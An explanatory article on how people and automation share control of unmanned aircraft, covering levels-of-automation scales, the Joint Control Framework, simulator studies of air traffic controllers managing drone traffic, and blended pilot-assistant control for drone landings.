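# Human Autonomy and Time Pressure in Shared Human-AI Control of Unmanned Aircraft

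## Who flies an unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Software flies it, a person flies it from a distance, or the two fly it together. Drones are used to carry parcels, inspect power lines, search for missing people and fight wars. On many flights, software steers, follows a route and keeps clear of other traffic, while a person sets the goal, watches and sometimes takes over. That person is called the operator, or usually the remote pilot where the law puts them in command of the flight.

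When a person and an autopilot share control of a drone, the person can have full authority over the flight but too little time to use it. An autopilot corrects the drone's balance many times a second, while a person needs seconds to notice a problem, understand it and respond. In ten seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have argued about how to divide work between people and machines since 1951, when a report by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better. The report listed improvising and exercising judgement among the strengths of people, and responding quickly to control signals and applying force smoothly among those of machines. Much of the vocabulary of drone control comes from this tradition and is older than the delivery drone.

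### One delivery, from order to landing

In a hypothetical but typical flight, a pharmacy sends medicine across a city in a small multirotor drone. The onboard autopilot turns a desired position or speed into motor commands. Software on the delivery company's computers plans the route. A drone traffic management service, called UTM in the United States and U-space in Europe, compares the plans of many drones and keeps them apart, largely without human help. The operator sits at a screen a few kilometres away.

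When the order arrives, the planning software checks the parcel's weight, the battery and the wind, and proposes a route. The route does not cross geofences, which are software boundaries that drones must stay inside or outside, such as a ring around a hospital helipad. The operator reviews the route and accepts it, changes it or refuses the flight. The traffic service then compares the plan with everyone else's and approves it or returns it with a later departure time. So far, the autopilot has only reported the state of its sensors and battery.

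The operator gives the launch command. The autopilot runs up the motors, makes the drone climb and holds it level against gusts, while the traffic service marks the flight as active. The planning software starts comparing actual battery use with its forecast. During the cruise, the autopilot follows the route, and the operator has almost nothing to do by hand. Many operators would be watching other drones by this point.

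Then a police helicopter enters the area. The traffic service closes a block of airspace, and the planning software computes three detours that the battery allows. The operator picks one, and the autopilot flies it. If the helicopter appears too close to leave time for these steps, the detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors, alerts and manoeuvres to keep an unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic, takes over. It turns the drone immediately, and the operator learns of the turn as it happens.

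The autopilot descends and hovers over the customer's garden. Image-recognition software marks something moving where the parcel should go. The planning software shows how many more minutes the aircraft can hover on its battery, and the traffic service keeps the airspace around the house reserved. The operator looks at the video, sees a child, and decides whether to wait, use the front drive or abandon the delivery. Afterwards the autopilot flies home and lands, the traffic service closes the plan, the planning software schedules a recharge, and the operator notes what went wrong.

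This operator never touched a joystick, yet made the choices on which the customer, the child and the helicopter crew would judge the flight.

### Manual, shared, traded and supervisory control

Under manual control, the operator moves the aircraft directly with a stick. Purely manual flight is rare because even hobbyist drones have stabilising software between the stick and the motors.

Shared control means that a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, though in a wider sense the term covers any division of control between people and machines. For example, an operator might steer through a gap between buildings while software weakens any stick movement that would bring the drone too near a wall. Traded control means that the person and the machine take turns. If the delivery operator switched off the automatic descent, landed the drone by joystick and then switched the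 autopilot back on, control would change hands twice. A computer that shares a task can make the person's work easier or extend what the person can do. A computer that has taken over a task can back up the person or replace them altogether.

Most of the delivery flight is under supervisory control, in which the machine runs the task while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, compared supervisory and manual control of an army unmanned aircraft in a talk that appears in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). In a small experiment, supervisory control helped under normal conditions. After a simulated accident it slowed things down, though the outcome was no worse than with manual control.

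Engineers also talk about a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that keeps a machine on course. In *Enough Fluff*, William Kaliardos (2022) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the agency's wording for future city air transport and sets out three positions. A human within the loop (more often "in the loop") always has direct control of the systems. A human on the loop supervises, monitors actively and can take full control at will. A human over the loop monitors passively and acts when the automation signals a need. "Out of the loop" can mean either that the design gives the person no part in a function or that a supervisor has lost track of what the machine is doing.

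These positions overlap. Kaliardos points out that airline pilots already switch on flight-path automation and take direct control when they need to. An alert that demands action could occur in all three positions. In the delivery flight, the same person is on the loop during the cruise and nearly in the loop over the garden.

Nearly every experiment on the subject measures the operator's workload and situation awareness. Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The two can vary independently. During cruise, an operator may have very little to do and not know that a helicopter is approaching. An operator who has just steered around that helicopter by hand may be working at the limit of their capacity and know exactly where everything is.

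### Human autonomy and machine autonomy

The word "autonomy" can be confusing because people apply it to both the human and the machine. Machine autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task without human input over a stated range of conditions, but usage is looser in practice. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) describes how some research papers use the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", while others tie it to mind, agency or free will.

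The book *Automated control and autonomy* defines human autonomy in the ordinary sense, as freedom to make choices and act on them without constraint from others. In a 2021 study of city drone traffic, Jonas Lundberg, Mattias Arvola and Karljohan Palmerius define it more in terms of thinking than acting, as the operator's freedom to reason and choose without being bound by authority or preconceptions.

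More machine autonomy need not mean less human autonomy, because the two can concern different choices. An autopilot that holds a drone steady takes over only the choice of motor speeds, which operators don't want to make, and frees their attention for decisions such as whether to fly at all. Human and machine autonomy can also both be low, as when a pilot steers a drone by hand along a corridor that a dispatcher has fixed, under orders not to leave it.

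The operator's autonomy and the planning software's compete when either could make a decision but only one does. If the software chose the detour, the operator would lose that decision, even if that freed much of their attention for other things.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, divides machine autonomy into two parts. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than the agency let them do. It feared the consequences of a failure and had a large team of engineers manage them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and use over-trust for cases where people let a machine run freely in a situation beyond its competence. In both cases, people decide how much freedom the machine gets,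 and only people are accountable for the result.

### Ten steps from manual to automatic

The best-known scale for grading the division of work between human and computer comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles with manipulator arms. The scale has ten steps, known as levels of automation, whereas people at the time tended to describe systems as either automated or not. Later authors usually reprint it in condensed form, which the table applies to the moment when the helicopter forces a detour.

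| Step | Division of work | The detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help | The operator works out a new route from the map |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options | The screen lists every open route |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three routes |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen shows one route, and the operator enters it or another |
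| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone turns once the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone turns after ten seconds unless the operator presses "cancel" |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The drone turns, and the screen reports it |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | The turn appears in a log that the operator can open |
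| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The screen reports only long detours |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | The drone turns with no report and no way to intervene |

Steps 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. At step 5 the machine needs the operator's consent to turn the drone, so if the operator is busy elsewhere, the drone stays on its old course, towards the helicopter. At step 6 the machine turns the drone without a response. Which step is safer depends on whether an unwanted turn would do more harm than no turn.

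The veto also works only if the operator has enough time to use it. If the window lasts ten seconds, an operator who needs eight to notice the message and judge the route has two seconds left to veto it. An operator who needs twelve cannot use the veto, so for that person step 6 works like step 7. Sheridan and Verplank's original wording gave the person plenty of time to stop the action, while the condensed version allows only a restricted time.

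Different parts of the delivery fall on different steps. The autopilot holds the drone level, which is about step 8, since the operator sees the corrections only by opening the data. The planned route needs the operator's consent, which is step 5. The operator picks the detour from three options, which is step 3. The emergency turn is step 7, because it happens first and appears on the screen afterwards. In the talk at the National Academies, Cummings complained that her students take the numbers literally and set out to design a "level five" system. She said one mission has several levels, which vary by task and even by phase of flight.

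### Four kinds of work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits each task into four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. The designer chooses a level of automation for each, from low to high. The designer first considers how that level would affect people's workload and situation awareness, and whether it would make them complacent or cause their skills to fade. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

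A plausible rating of the delivery flight on both scales looks like this.

| Part of the flight | Ten-step scale | Gathering | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding level in gusts | 8 | High | High | High | High |
| Approving the route | 5 | High | High | Medium | High |
| Picking a detour | 3 | High | High | Low | High |
| Emergency turn | 7 | High | High | High | High |
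| Obstacle in the garden | 2 | High | Low | Low | High |

Choosing a detour and responding to movement in the garden are one step apart on the older scale, and the operator decides in both cases. But for the detour, the planning software has already done the analysis. The operator picks from three routes, relying on whatever rule removed the others, and needs a display that compares the three. In the garden, the software marks only that something is moving, so the operator needs a good camera and time to work out that it is a child.

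The action column is high all the way down. Who moves the aircraft thus reveals very little about who decides. (A later scheme, with six levels of cognitive control, grades the decisions themselves by how close they lie to the purpose of the flight.)

### The dispute over levels

Many researchers now doubt that such scales are very useful. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues agreed and gave further reasons. A list of levels suggests that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing the rest of the work. The order of the levels is unreliable because it is not always clear which of two actions is "higher". The levels also encourage designers to think of work as a sequence when much of it happens at the same time, and they leave out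 teamwork, in which human and machine help each other with a shared task.

The delivery flight partly supports this. While the operator studies the detours, the autopilot keeps balancing the drone and the detect-and-avoid system keeps scanning. An average of their levels of autonomy would not describe any of them.

A more serious criticism is that the levels do not predict how people perform. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had found regular effects of higher automation on performance, workload and situation awareness. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. For each experiment, they reported the rank correlation between the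 degree of automation and performance on the main task in routine conditions. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance.

| Participants | Correlation with routine performance |
|---|---|
| Military personnel routing unmanned aircraft, outside their own specialty | −0.82 |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 |
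| Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 |

Designers can't derive a rule from that column. The evidence on both sides is limited, though. There were only five experiments, and a zero means only that the experimenters found no statistically significant ranking, which can happen with a small group of professionals even when an effect exists. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method, which they borrowed from the meta-analysis, and they accept that levels may predict performance in simple settings. The figures weaken the case for applying results from student experiments to a working control room.

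Practitioners have had similar trouble with levels of automation. Several airlines wrote rigid levels into their rules for pilots, found that the combinations of autoflight features could not be ranked in order, and went back to letting pilots choose the combination that suits the situation. According to Kaliardos, the FAA does not use levels when it approves an aircraft design either. Its specialists may examine hundreds of functions and how the manufacturer has automated each one, and a category would hide the detail they need.

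The main defence comes from David Kaber, an industrial engineer, in a 2018 article that drew replies from Jamieson and Skraaning and others. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, summarises the case. Kaber holds that the critics confuse levels of automation with levels of autonomy. He adds that engineers must eventually specify, for every design, who does what in which situation, and that levels are convenient for this. He admits that the experimental results conflict and wants finer levels with fuller descriptions of how people respond to them. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that after some 65 years the problem is more likely to be the concept itself, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

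Both sides have a point, because they expect different things from a scale. Somebody has to specify whether the delivery drone turns after ten seconds without a reply, and "step 6, for detours" does that clearly. But that label can't be used to predict how often a tired operator with four other drones on the screen will catch a bad detour in time, which only a trial with such operators could show. Kaber later recommended using levels for early concepts and adding other methods as a design matures, including studies of prototypes and of how operators adapt in real use (*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, 2019). Sheridan, in a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and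 expected it to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Better predictions would still leave one gap. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) observe in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and … control systems* that older models tend to assume one automated system with one level. Operators today work with several systems at once. Engineers have often added these one by one, and the systems may not exchange information. In the delivery flight, the planning software could be waiting for the operator to pick one of three detours when the detect-and-avoid system turns the drone and makes all three out of date. This could happen even with each system working at its proper level. To find the problem, an analyst would have to know what each system and the operator were doing at that second.

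## Human autonomy at six levels of control

The Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson proposed in 2020, is a method for making that kind of record. An analyst takes a short episode of work, such as one landing, and notes the time and level of every exchange of information or control between a person and a machine. The levels describe the kind of thinking involved, whether a person or a machine does it, unlike the ten-step scale of automation, which grades how much of a task the machine does.

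Lundberg and Johansson merged the levels of three older models into six. Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes a technical system, from its purpose down to its parts. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods's extended control model describes what a person does, from setting targets down to tracking them. Models of situation awareness describe what the person knows. The three come from different theories, but their levels correspond fairly well.

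| Level | Name | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Frames | What kind of situation is this? |
| 5 | Effects | What should the work achieve? |
| 4 | Values | How much of each goal is enough, and which one gives way? |
| 3 | Generic plans | Which reusable plan or pattern fits? |
| 2 | Implementation | How does the plan apply here, with these resources? |
| 1 | Physical action | Where are the objects, and what moves them? |

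The top two levels concern why people do the work, the middle two what they do, and the bottom two how they do it.

The analyst also sorts the notes by type. The operator can get information at a perception point, decide something at a decision point, and change something at an action point. The notation, called the Score, has six parallel lines, one for each level, with time running from left to right as in sheet music. The analyst marks each point on the line for its level.

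A control's level depends on what it governs. A lever that sets a drone's speed is on level 1, while a lever that sets how the software balances two goals is on level 4. An operator who wants to change the balance but has only speed levers has to work out how speed affects the balance. The Score shows such gaps, in this case between a decision on level 4 and an action on level 1.

In one of the framework's two worked examples, a tower controller clears an aircraft to land. The controller reads the aircraft's position from the radar screen, checks the wind and looks along the runway, then has to work upwards from this physical information to the judgement that the aircraft may land. The other example is a design for city drone traffic, in which a heat map shows congestion. Congestion is already a level 4 measure, and the operator can set a limit on it directly. The software then refuses take-off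 to some drones. The operator may have to work downwards to find out how the software calculated the congestion figure or why it refused those drones.

The machine is sometimes in control. When a ground-proximity warning to pull up sounds, an airline pilot has no real choice but to obey. Lundberg and Johansson treat the warning system as in control at that moment.

When they published the framework, they had not yet used it in a complete design project or measured how difficult it was to apply.

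### An ambulance helicopter on all six levels

*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) used the six levels to design a future service for managing drones over a city. In one part of its main scenario, a fictional air traffic controller named Sam hears on the radio that an ambulance helicopter is approaching the Vrinnevi hospital, where drone traffic is heavy.

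Sam has to recognise what is happening before she can plan for it. If she frames the event as a landing at the hospital (level 6), she needs to protect the airspace over the hospital. In a workshop on the scenario, one participant pointed out that the helicopter might land somewhere else. If it did, closing the airspace over the hospital would protect the wrong place.

The effect Sam wants (level 5) is a safe landing, even if parcels arrive late. She has to weigh safety against delay (level 4), including how much delay is acceptable and whether any drone may stay, such as one carrying blood to the same hospital. The workshop showed that nobody had settled on a principle for deciding who gets priority.

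For the generic plan (level 3), Sam can choose a temporary geofence in one place, a geofence that moves with the helicopter, or a tube of airspace for the helicopter alone. She picks the temporary geofence. To implement it (level 2), she places it at this hospital for this landing and sends drones round it, clockwise at the bottom flight level and anticlockwise at the top one. This depends on the drone operators being able to comply at short notice. On the physical level (level 1), the drones turn. Sam does not steer any of them, and there is a limit to how quickly they can get out of the way.

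The design gives these levels to different parties. Sam sets values, such as acceptable risk, congestion and noise, and chooses the plans. The drone companies' systems carry out the plans and fly the drones. Goals come from the companies, from local government, and from national and international rules. Most of the framing, such as the assumption that somebody has to manage the airspace centrally, is already in the traffic management service before Sam starts her shift.

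### The Computer in Brussels

An air traffic controller can handle about 7 to 15 aircraft in a sector at once, watching each one and talking to its pilot. There could be hundreds of drones over a city, and they would cross the screen much faster because the distances are short. Lundberg and colleagues therefore assumed that software would keep individual drones apart, while people would manage closed areas, emergencies and the amount of traffic.

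The researchers tested and refined this idea in two workshops and a simulator. Four people took part in the first workshop. Three worked with air traffic control, and two were also airport managers. The fourth worked on incident management and airport equipment, and flew drones as a hobby. The participants watched simulated drone traffic, set up geofences and saw how the traffic responded. From the recordings, the researchers identified 19 situations that could cause problems. Some were part of regular traffic, such as drone taxis mixing with arriving aircraft. Others were disturbances, including bad weather, noise, solar flares and rogue drones. The rest were events, either scheduled, like a football match, or unscheduled, like a fire or a police operation.

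The participants repeatedly mentioned "The Computer in Brussels", meaning a centralised, automated system that air traffic controllers obey but do not control. The phrase probably alludes to Eurocontrol, the Brussels organisation that coordinates air traffic flow across Europe. Lundberg and colleagues borrowed the phrase for the automated traffic manager in their own design.

They then wrote five scenarios, two about running the traffic and three about planning the airspace beforehand. They listed arguments for and against the design choices in each and selected Sam's story for further work. Besides the ambulance, Sam deals with a delivery truck that launches 15 drones, two competing delivery hubs, and a football match where only the television company's drones may fly.

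Five people with air traffic control experience discussed this story in the second workshop, which was held by video. They liked that geofences could be put up and removed as needed. But they said ordinary flights never run exactly on time, so somebody would always have to replan. They also asked whether the operator would have time to respond to the helicopter. If not, they concluded, the designers would have to automate the response or the operator would have to delegate it.

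The simulator models drone services, individual drones and control authorities separately, and simulates the negotiations between them. When a user moves a geofence or changes a flight level, the services have to renegotiate their plans. Each drone has a simple routine for avoiding others nearby. The software also predicts where planned routes will bring drones too close together, and can run the traffic on fast-forward.

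### Three minutes and 23 seconds of planning

Time had come up so often in the second workshop that the researchers timed one part of the story, in which two delivery companies fly drones from hubs close to each other and their routes cross. In the original version, Sam resolves the conflicts during the evening rush, when the drones are already flying. The researchers moved this work to before take-off and ran it in the simulator.

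The operator spends the first minute finding out what is wrong. The operator loads the two planned services, notices after 16 seconds that their routes cross, and starts a simulation of each. Once the operator fast-forwards, conflict markers appear at 1:08, some of them over the hubs, where drones take off and land. At 1:47 the operator adds a geofence around each hub that admits only drones from the company that owns the hub.

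Conflicts remain in the space between the hubs because both companies use the same altitudes. At 2:40 the operator changes the flight level of one service, then fast-forwards again to check for new conflicts. At 3:23 the operator decides that the two services are clear of each other.

The published timeline contains 15 perceptions, 10 decisions and 6 actions. Every perception and action is at level 2 or 3, and every decision is at levels 4 to 6. The operator was deciding about purposes and priorities while looking at routes, markers and geofences. The simulator displayed nothing about the higher levels, such as how many conflicts would be too many, so the operator had to judge that.

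The 3 minutes and 23 seconds gives a rough sense of scale but doesn't measure how fast controllers work, because the researchers played the scenario themselves, several times. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers about 12 kilometres in that time, so a controller who started planning only when the radio call came could easily be too late.

### Freedom at one level and its cost at another

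Lundberg and colleagues decided early on that Sam would not be able to steer individual drones, because too many would be in the air at once. They argue that freedom at a low level of control can also prevent freedom at higher levels. A controller who steered every drone would have no time or attention left to plan ahead, let alone to question whether the situation was what it seemed. They add that a person who can only steer is largely under the automation's control, because everything above steering has already been decided elsewhere.

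Freedom at a high level of control also has a drawback, because someone who works with goals and plans depends on the means that the designers foresaw. The simulator was designed for free flight, in which drones choose their own routes and geofences keep them out of certain places. If Sam saw that a tube would suit the helicopter better, she could not create one, because the software did not include tubes. She might not even think of using one. A simulator built around a grid of tubes would have made that solution easy to suggest.

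The display has a similar influence. The simulator marked conflicts between drones with coloured crosses, which drew the operator's attention to those conflicts. A map layer showing crowds or noise might have led the operator to think about safety on the ground. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that making a system more efficient for one way of seeing the situation can make that view harder to question.

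Human autonomy also depends on when the operator acts. Planning before take-off leaves more options and more time to reconsider than acting once the drones are in the air. Lundberg and colleagues therefore argue that automation can increase human autonomy, because if software manages the flights from minute to minute, people can do their thinking earlier, when they have more options.

Early choices also bind people later, often people other than those who made them. Once Sam approves a plan for the two delivery services, the companies have to follow it. Regulators' goals and performance measures bind Sam in turn, and a decision by the system's designers may bind everyone who uses the system for as long as it runs.

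This arrangement may not last, because the software could also take over much of what Sam does on the higher levels. If everyone agrees that the problem is conflicts between drones, people may be tempted to keep improving the software's ability to resolve them and leave her out. Lundberg and colleagues note that she could then regain some autonomy only if she could see how the software makes its decisions and had new ways to influence them.

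### Is the planner more autonomous?

Lundberg and colleagues conclude that a system arguably increases human autonomy if it lets controllers plan and regulate instead of steering. This is surprising, because the controllers can no longer direct individual aircraft. The conclusion follows in part from their definition of autonomy, taken from a 2014 article by Stensson and Jansson. The definition concerns freedom to reason, so time to think counts for more than direct control. The same change reduces autonomy in the ordinary sense, which includes acting on one's choices.

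So they do use "autonomy" narrowly, although they say so at the start. More seriously, their definition also requires freedom from authority, yet by their own account, rules and regulations limit what controllers can do on levels 4 to 6. Sam has given up level 1 without gaining full autonomy at the top levels, which leaves her with levels 2 and 3 and some time. Time makes free reasoning possible, but a controller with plenty of it could still be choosing among geofences that someone else wrote.

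The answer also depends on whom we compare Sam with. She is better off than someone trying to steer hundreds of drones by hand, but nobody could do that job. A present-day controller both plans the traffic and instructs each aircraft, and compared with that person Sam has lost the ability to instruct individual aircraft. Whether she has gained more than she lost depends on whether her plans take effect. Suppose she realises that the helicopter will land in a park and not at the hospital. If she can change the plan and get the drones out of the way in time, control over plans is worth more than control over a few drones. If the software has no procedure for this, she can't move the drones by planning or by steering.

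Lundberg and colleagues' second answer is more convincing. They write that a person's autonomy is always relative to their mandate, meaning what they have the authority to decide. For the whole system to work, some people have to follow goals that others set. A delivery company that wants short routes may have to give way to urban planners who want less noise. Sam's geofence around a delivery hub helps the hub's owner by taking airspace away from its competitor. When people choose the levels at which they want to be autonomous, they always limit the choices of others, so the design of such systems is "inherently a question of power". A mandate also brings accountability, including the responsibility to set goals that others can follow.

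Designers can apply this second answer by asking, for each level of control, who may decide and whether that person has the time and means to do so. Other accounts of human autonomy add further conditions, such as being able to refuse.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Lundberg and colleagues rate the realism of their simulation as medium and that of their scenarios as low. They did no field test and do not claim to have a verified design. They used the scenarios to develop a theory of autonomy, and did not measure anyone's autonomy or have controllers manage the traffic under time pressure.

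### Ten controllers and the airspace around Rotterdam

Researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands did put controllers under that kind of pressure. For *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation*, Janisch, Wen and colleagues recruited ten licensed air traffic controllers, eight of them current or former tower controllers. The volunteers connected from home to a simulation of the airspace around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. After training, each worked through three 15-minute scenarios, each with five crewed aircraft and 20 or 22 drones.

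The controllers could close and reopen blocks of airspace by switching geofences on and off, and an automated traffic system immediately rerouted the drones. They could also order a single drone to circle, resume its flight, head for an emergency landing site or land at once. They could not give a drone a new route or control the crewed aircraft. They had to keep drones and crewed aircraft apart while disturbing the drones' routes as little as possible. The minimum distances were 1,000 metres horizontally and 500 feet vertically. Half the controllers had to consider only the horizontal distance, but this made no significant difference to the results.

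The scenarios contained eight conflicts per controller, or 80 in all. The controllers prevented most of them but had 17 losses of separation, and in every case the drone was inside both the horizontal and vertical limits. In the closest, a surveillance drone came within 46 metres horizontally and 19 feet vertically of an ambulance helicopter. Five of the losses involved ambulance helicopters, which made only 20 flights in the experiment, and three involved commercial aircraft, which made 70. The helicopters left the airport at low altitude and headed straight for their destinations, the kind of traffic that worried the Swedish controllers.

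Late detection does not explain the losses. On average, controllers had begun looking into the problem more than two minutes before each loss. They had no other work to do, and their questionnaire answers gave no sign of overload. They also believed they had kept the traffic safe.

Janisch and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to how controllers used the geofences. Controllers were meant to close large areas and rely on the software to route drones around them. Three worked in this "passive" way and had no losses. The other seven worked "actively", closing small blocks in front of a particular drone to push it onto the path they had in mind, much as they would direct an aircraft by radio. All 17 losses occurred among six of these seven. The software sometimes sent the drone a different way than the controller expected, and each new geofence also diverted other drones. On average, the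 ten controllers changed the active geofences 37 times in 15 minutes, or about once every 24 seconds.

There were also simpler causes. The researchers reviewed the recordings and attributed seven losses to controllers misjudging the required distance on the screen, and four to controllers relying on a conflict-detection tool that ignored altitude. In two cases another conflict had distracted the controller, and in one it was unclear when an aircraft would take off. The researchers could not establish the cause of the other three.

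On the six levels, a geofence is a tool for generic plans, but most of the controllers wanted to decide where a particular drone should go. Their losses fit the Swedish argument that steering drones one by one leaves too little attention for the whole. They fit the other half of the argument equally well, because the controllers wanted to do something the designers had not provided for and had to improvise with a tool meant for something else. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because none of the controllers could give a drone a new route. The controllers also chose their own way of working, so the three passive ones may have differed from the rest in other respects.

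*Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a doctoral thesis (Janisch, 2026), brings together the Rotterdam experiment and two earlier simulations. In the first simulation, controllers had only geofences, which were not enough for them to convey to the software how they wanted drones to go. The second, a Delft simulation, offered rerouting commands. Most controllers there worked actively, which helped in imminent conflicts, but they preferred the passive approach when they were busy. Neither approach suited every situation. Across the three simulations, Janisch judges the passive approach safer overall and keeps direct commands as a last resort.

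The thesis recommends more fixed separation between drones and crewed aircraft, more predictable rerouting, and a separate airspace manager to take over the tower controller's drone work. In the Rotterdam experiment, nine of the ten controllers said such a post would be necessary. One person would then plan drone airspace while another controlled crewed aircraft. They would need clear procedures for who acts when a drone and an aircraft are about to meet, and agreeing on that also takes time.

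### What controllers would hand over

Lundberg has since combined the six levels, which describe the kind of thinking, with levels of automation, which describe how much of it the machine does. In 2026, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou used the resulting grid in online workshops to assess six designs for digital assistants in aviation. Most of the assistants spanned several levels of automation, so a single automation level would have described them poorly. Including the six levels showed what the person or machine controlled, as well as which of them controlled it.

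*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) applied both scales to crewed aircraft on long routes over Sweden, where controllers expect more traffic and fewer staff. A small group of air traffic control experts, including two with 25 and 35 years of experience, discussed an assistant that could take over parts of a controller's work. Two of the group tried it in a simulator. If the controller did not answer one of its messages before a timer ran out, the assistant took a default action, much as on step 6 of the ten-step scale.

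The controllers thought the assistant could usefully coordinate a flight near the border with a neighbouring sector. They were much less happy to let it take charge of one aircraft and resolve its conflicts with three others. Any of those three might request a new route at any time and upset the solution, and the controllers did not know how the assistant would respond. They also worried about losing their own skills if the assistant dealt with most conflicts and handed back the difficult ones.

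During the workshop, the group designed a more modest task for the assistant. An aircraft flying from Norway to Poland across Sweden may have to wait up to 30 minutes before it can turn onto a shorter, direct route. The controller now has to keep checking whether the turn is possible. The assistant would do this instead and report when the direct route was clear of restricted areas. The controller would then need about ten seconds to check that the route was also clear of other aircraft.

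The controllers trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but wanted to check for other aircraft themselves. Both checks are on level 2 and use tools that controllers already have, so the level of control cannot explain the difference. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues suggest that the controllers may have trusted one tool more than the other. Or they may have been more cautious about conflicts because that check protects safety, while the direct route only saves fuel. The workshop was too small to tell which explanation is right.

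## Mixing the pilot's commands with the machine's

The controllers in these studies acted over tens of seconds or minutes, but a person flying a drone by joystick shares control on a much shorter scale. The pilot and the software may both issue a command within the same second, but the aircraft can carry out only one, so the designer needs a rule for combining them. The software can average the two commands, or it can pass on the pilot's command unless it is dangerous. After a fault, the software can measure how much control the aircraft has left and use that to decide who should fly.

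### Blending

A blend is a weighted average:

command sent = a × pilot's command + (1 − a) × machine's command

The weight a ranges from 0, where the machine flies alone, to 1, where the pilot does. If a is 0.5 and the pilot commands 2 metres per second forwards while the machine commands 1, the drone flies forwards at 1.5 metres per second.

Averaging works badly when the pilot and the machine disagree about direction. Suppose a drone is heading for a tree. The pilot steers left at 2 metres per second and the machine steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would miss the tree, but when a = 0.5 they cancel out and the drone hits it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robot arms, where blending two collision-free commands can cause a collision.

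To be useful, the machine needs an estimate of where the pilot wants to go, which it usually has to infer from the stick movements. The estimate can set *a* directly, so that the machine's share grows with its confidence in the goal. The estimate can also shape the machine's command. In one method, built for robot arms, the software works out the best action for every possible goal and weights each action by the probability that the person wants that goal. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, tried this method on a simulated drone and found that a wrong estimate could reinforce itself. The drone's momentum carried it past the target and closer to another platform. The software then rated that platform as a more likely goal and steered towards it.

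### Novices landing with a hidden assistant

Backman and colleagues fixed a at 0.5 in their own assistant, so the drone flew at the average of the pilot's velocity and the assistant's. All the guessing went into choosing the assistant's velocity. Even with equal weights, the assistant could have more influence than the pilot, because it could command up to 1.2 metres per second, while participants' average stick commands when they flew alone ranged from 0.09 to 0.44. If a pilot commanded 0.4 towards one platform and the assistant commanded 1.2 in the opposite direction, the drone would fly away from the pilot's platform at 0.4.

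The researchers discouraged such conflicts in training. The assistant, a neural network, learned by trial and error in simulation, flying with simulated pilots who varied in skill, speed and willingness to follow its lead. It gained points for landing safely on any platform and lost points for departing from the pilot's command, landing fast, or landing far from the platform the pilot wanted. When the researchers removed the distance penalty, the assistant sometimes landed on the wrong platform when flying with the least skilled simulated pilots.

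Then 28 people landed a real drone on one of nine platforms, each half a metre square. They stood 11 metres from the centre platform, a distance at which depth is hard to judge, and floodlights removed the shadows that might have helped. Each person made ten landings alone and ten with the assistant, and half started with the assistant. The assistant did not receive the target platform as input.

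| | Alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 51.4% | 98.2% |
| Average distance from the target | 0.33 m | 0.09 m |
| Time per metre of starting distance | 10.3 s | 6.9 s |

The worst participant with assistance succeeded in 90% of landings, compared with 80% for the best participant flying alone. Piloting experience predicted how accurately people landed alone but made no detectable difference once they had help. The assistant did little when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from the target, and did more as the pilot's goal became clear. So the pilots still chose the platform, but the software provided much of the skill in reaching it.

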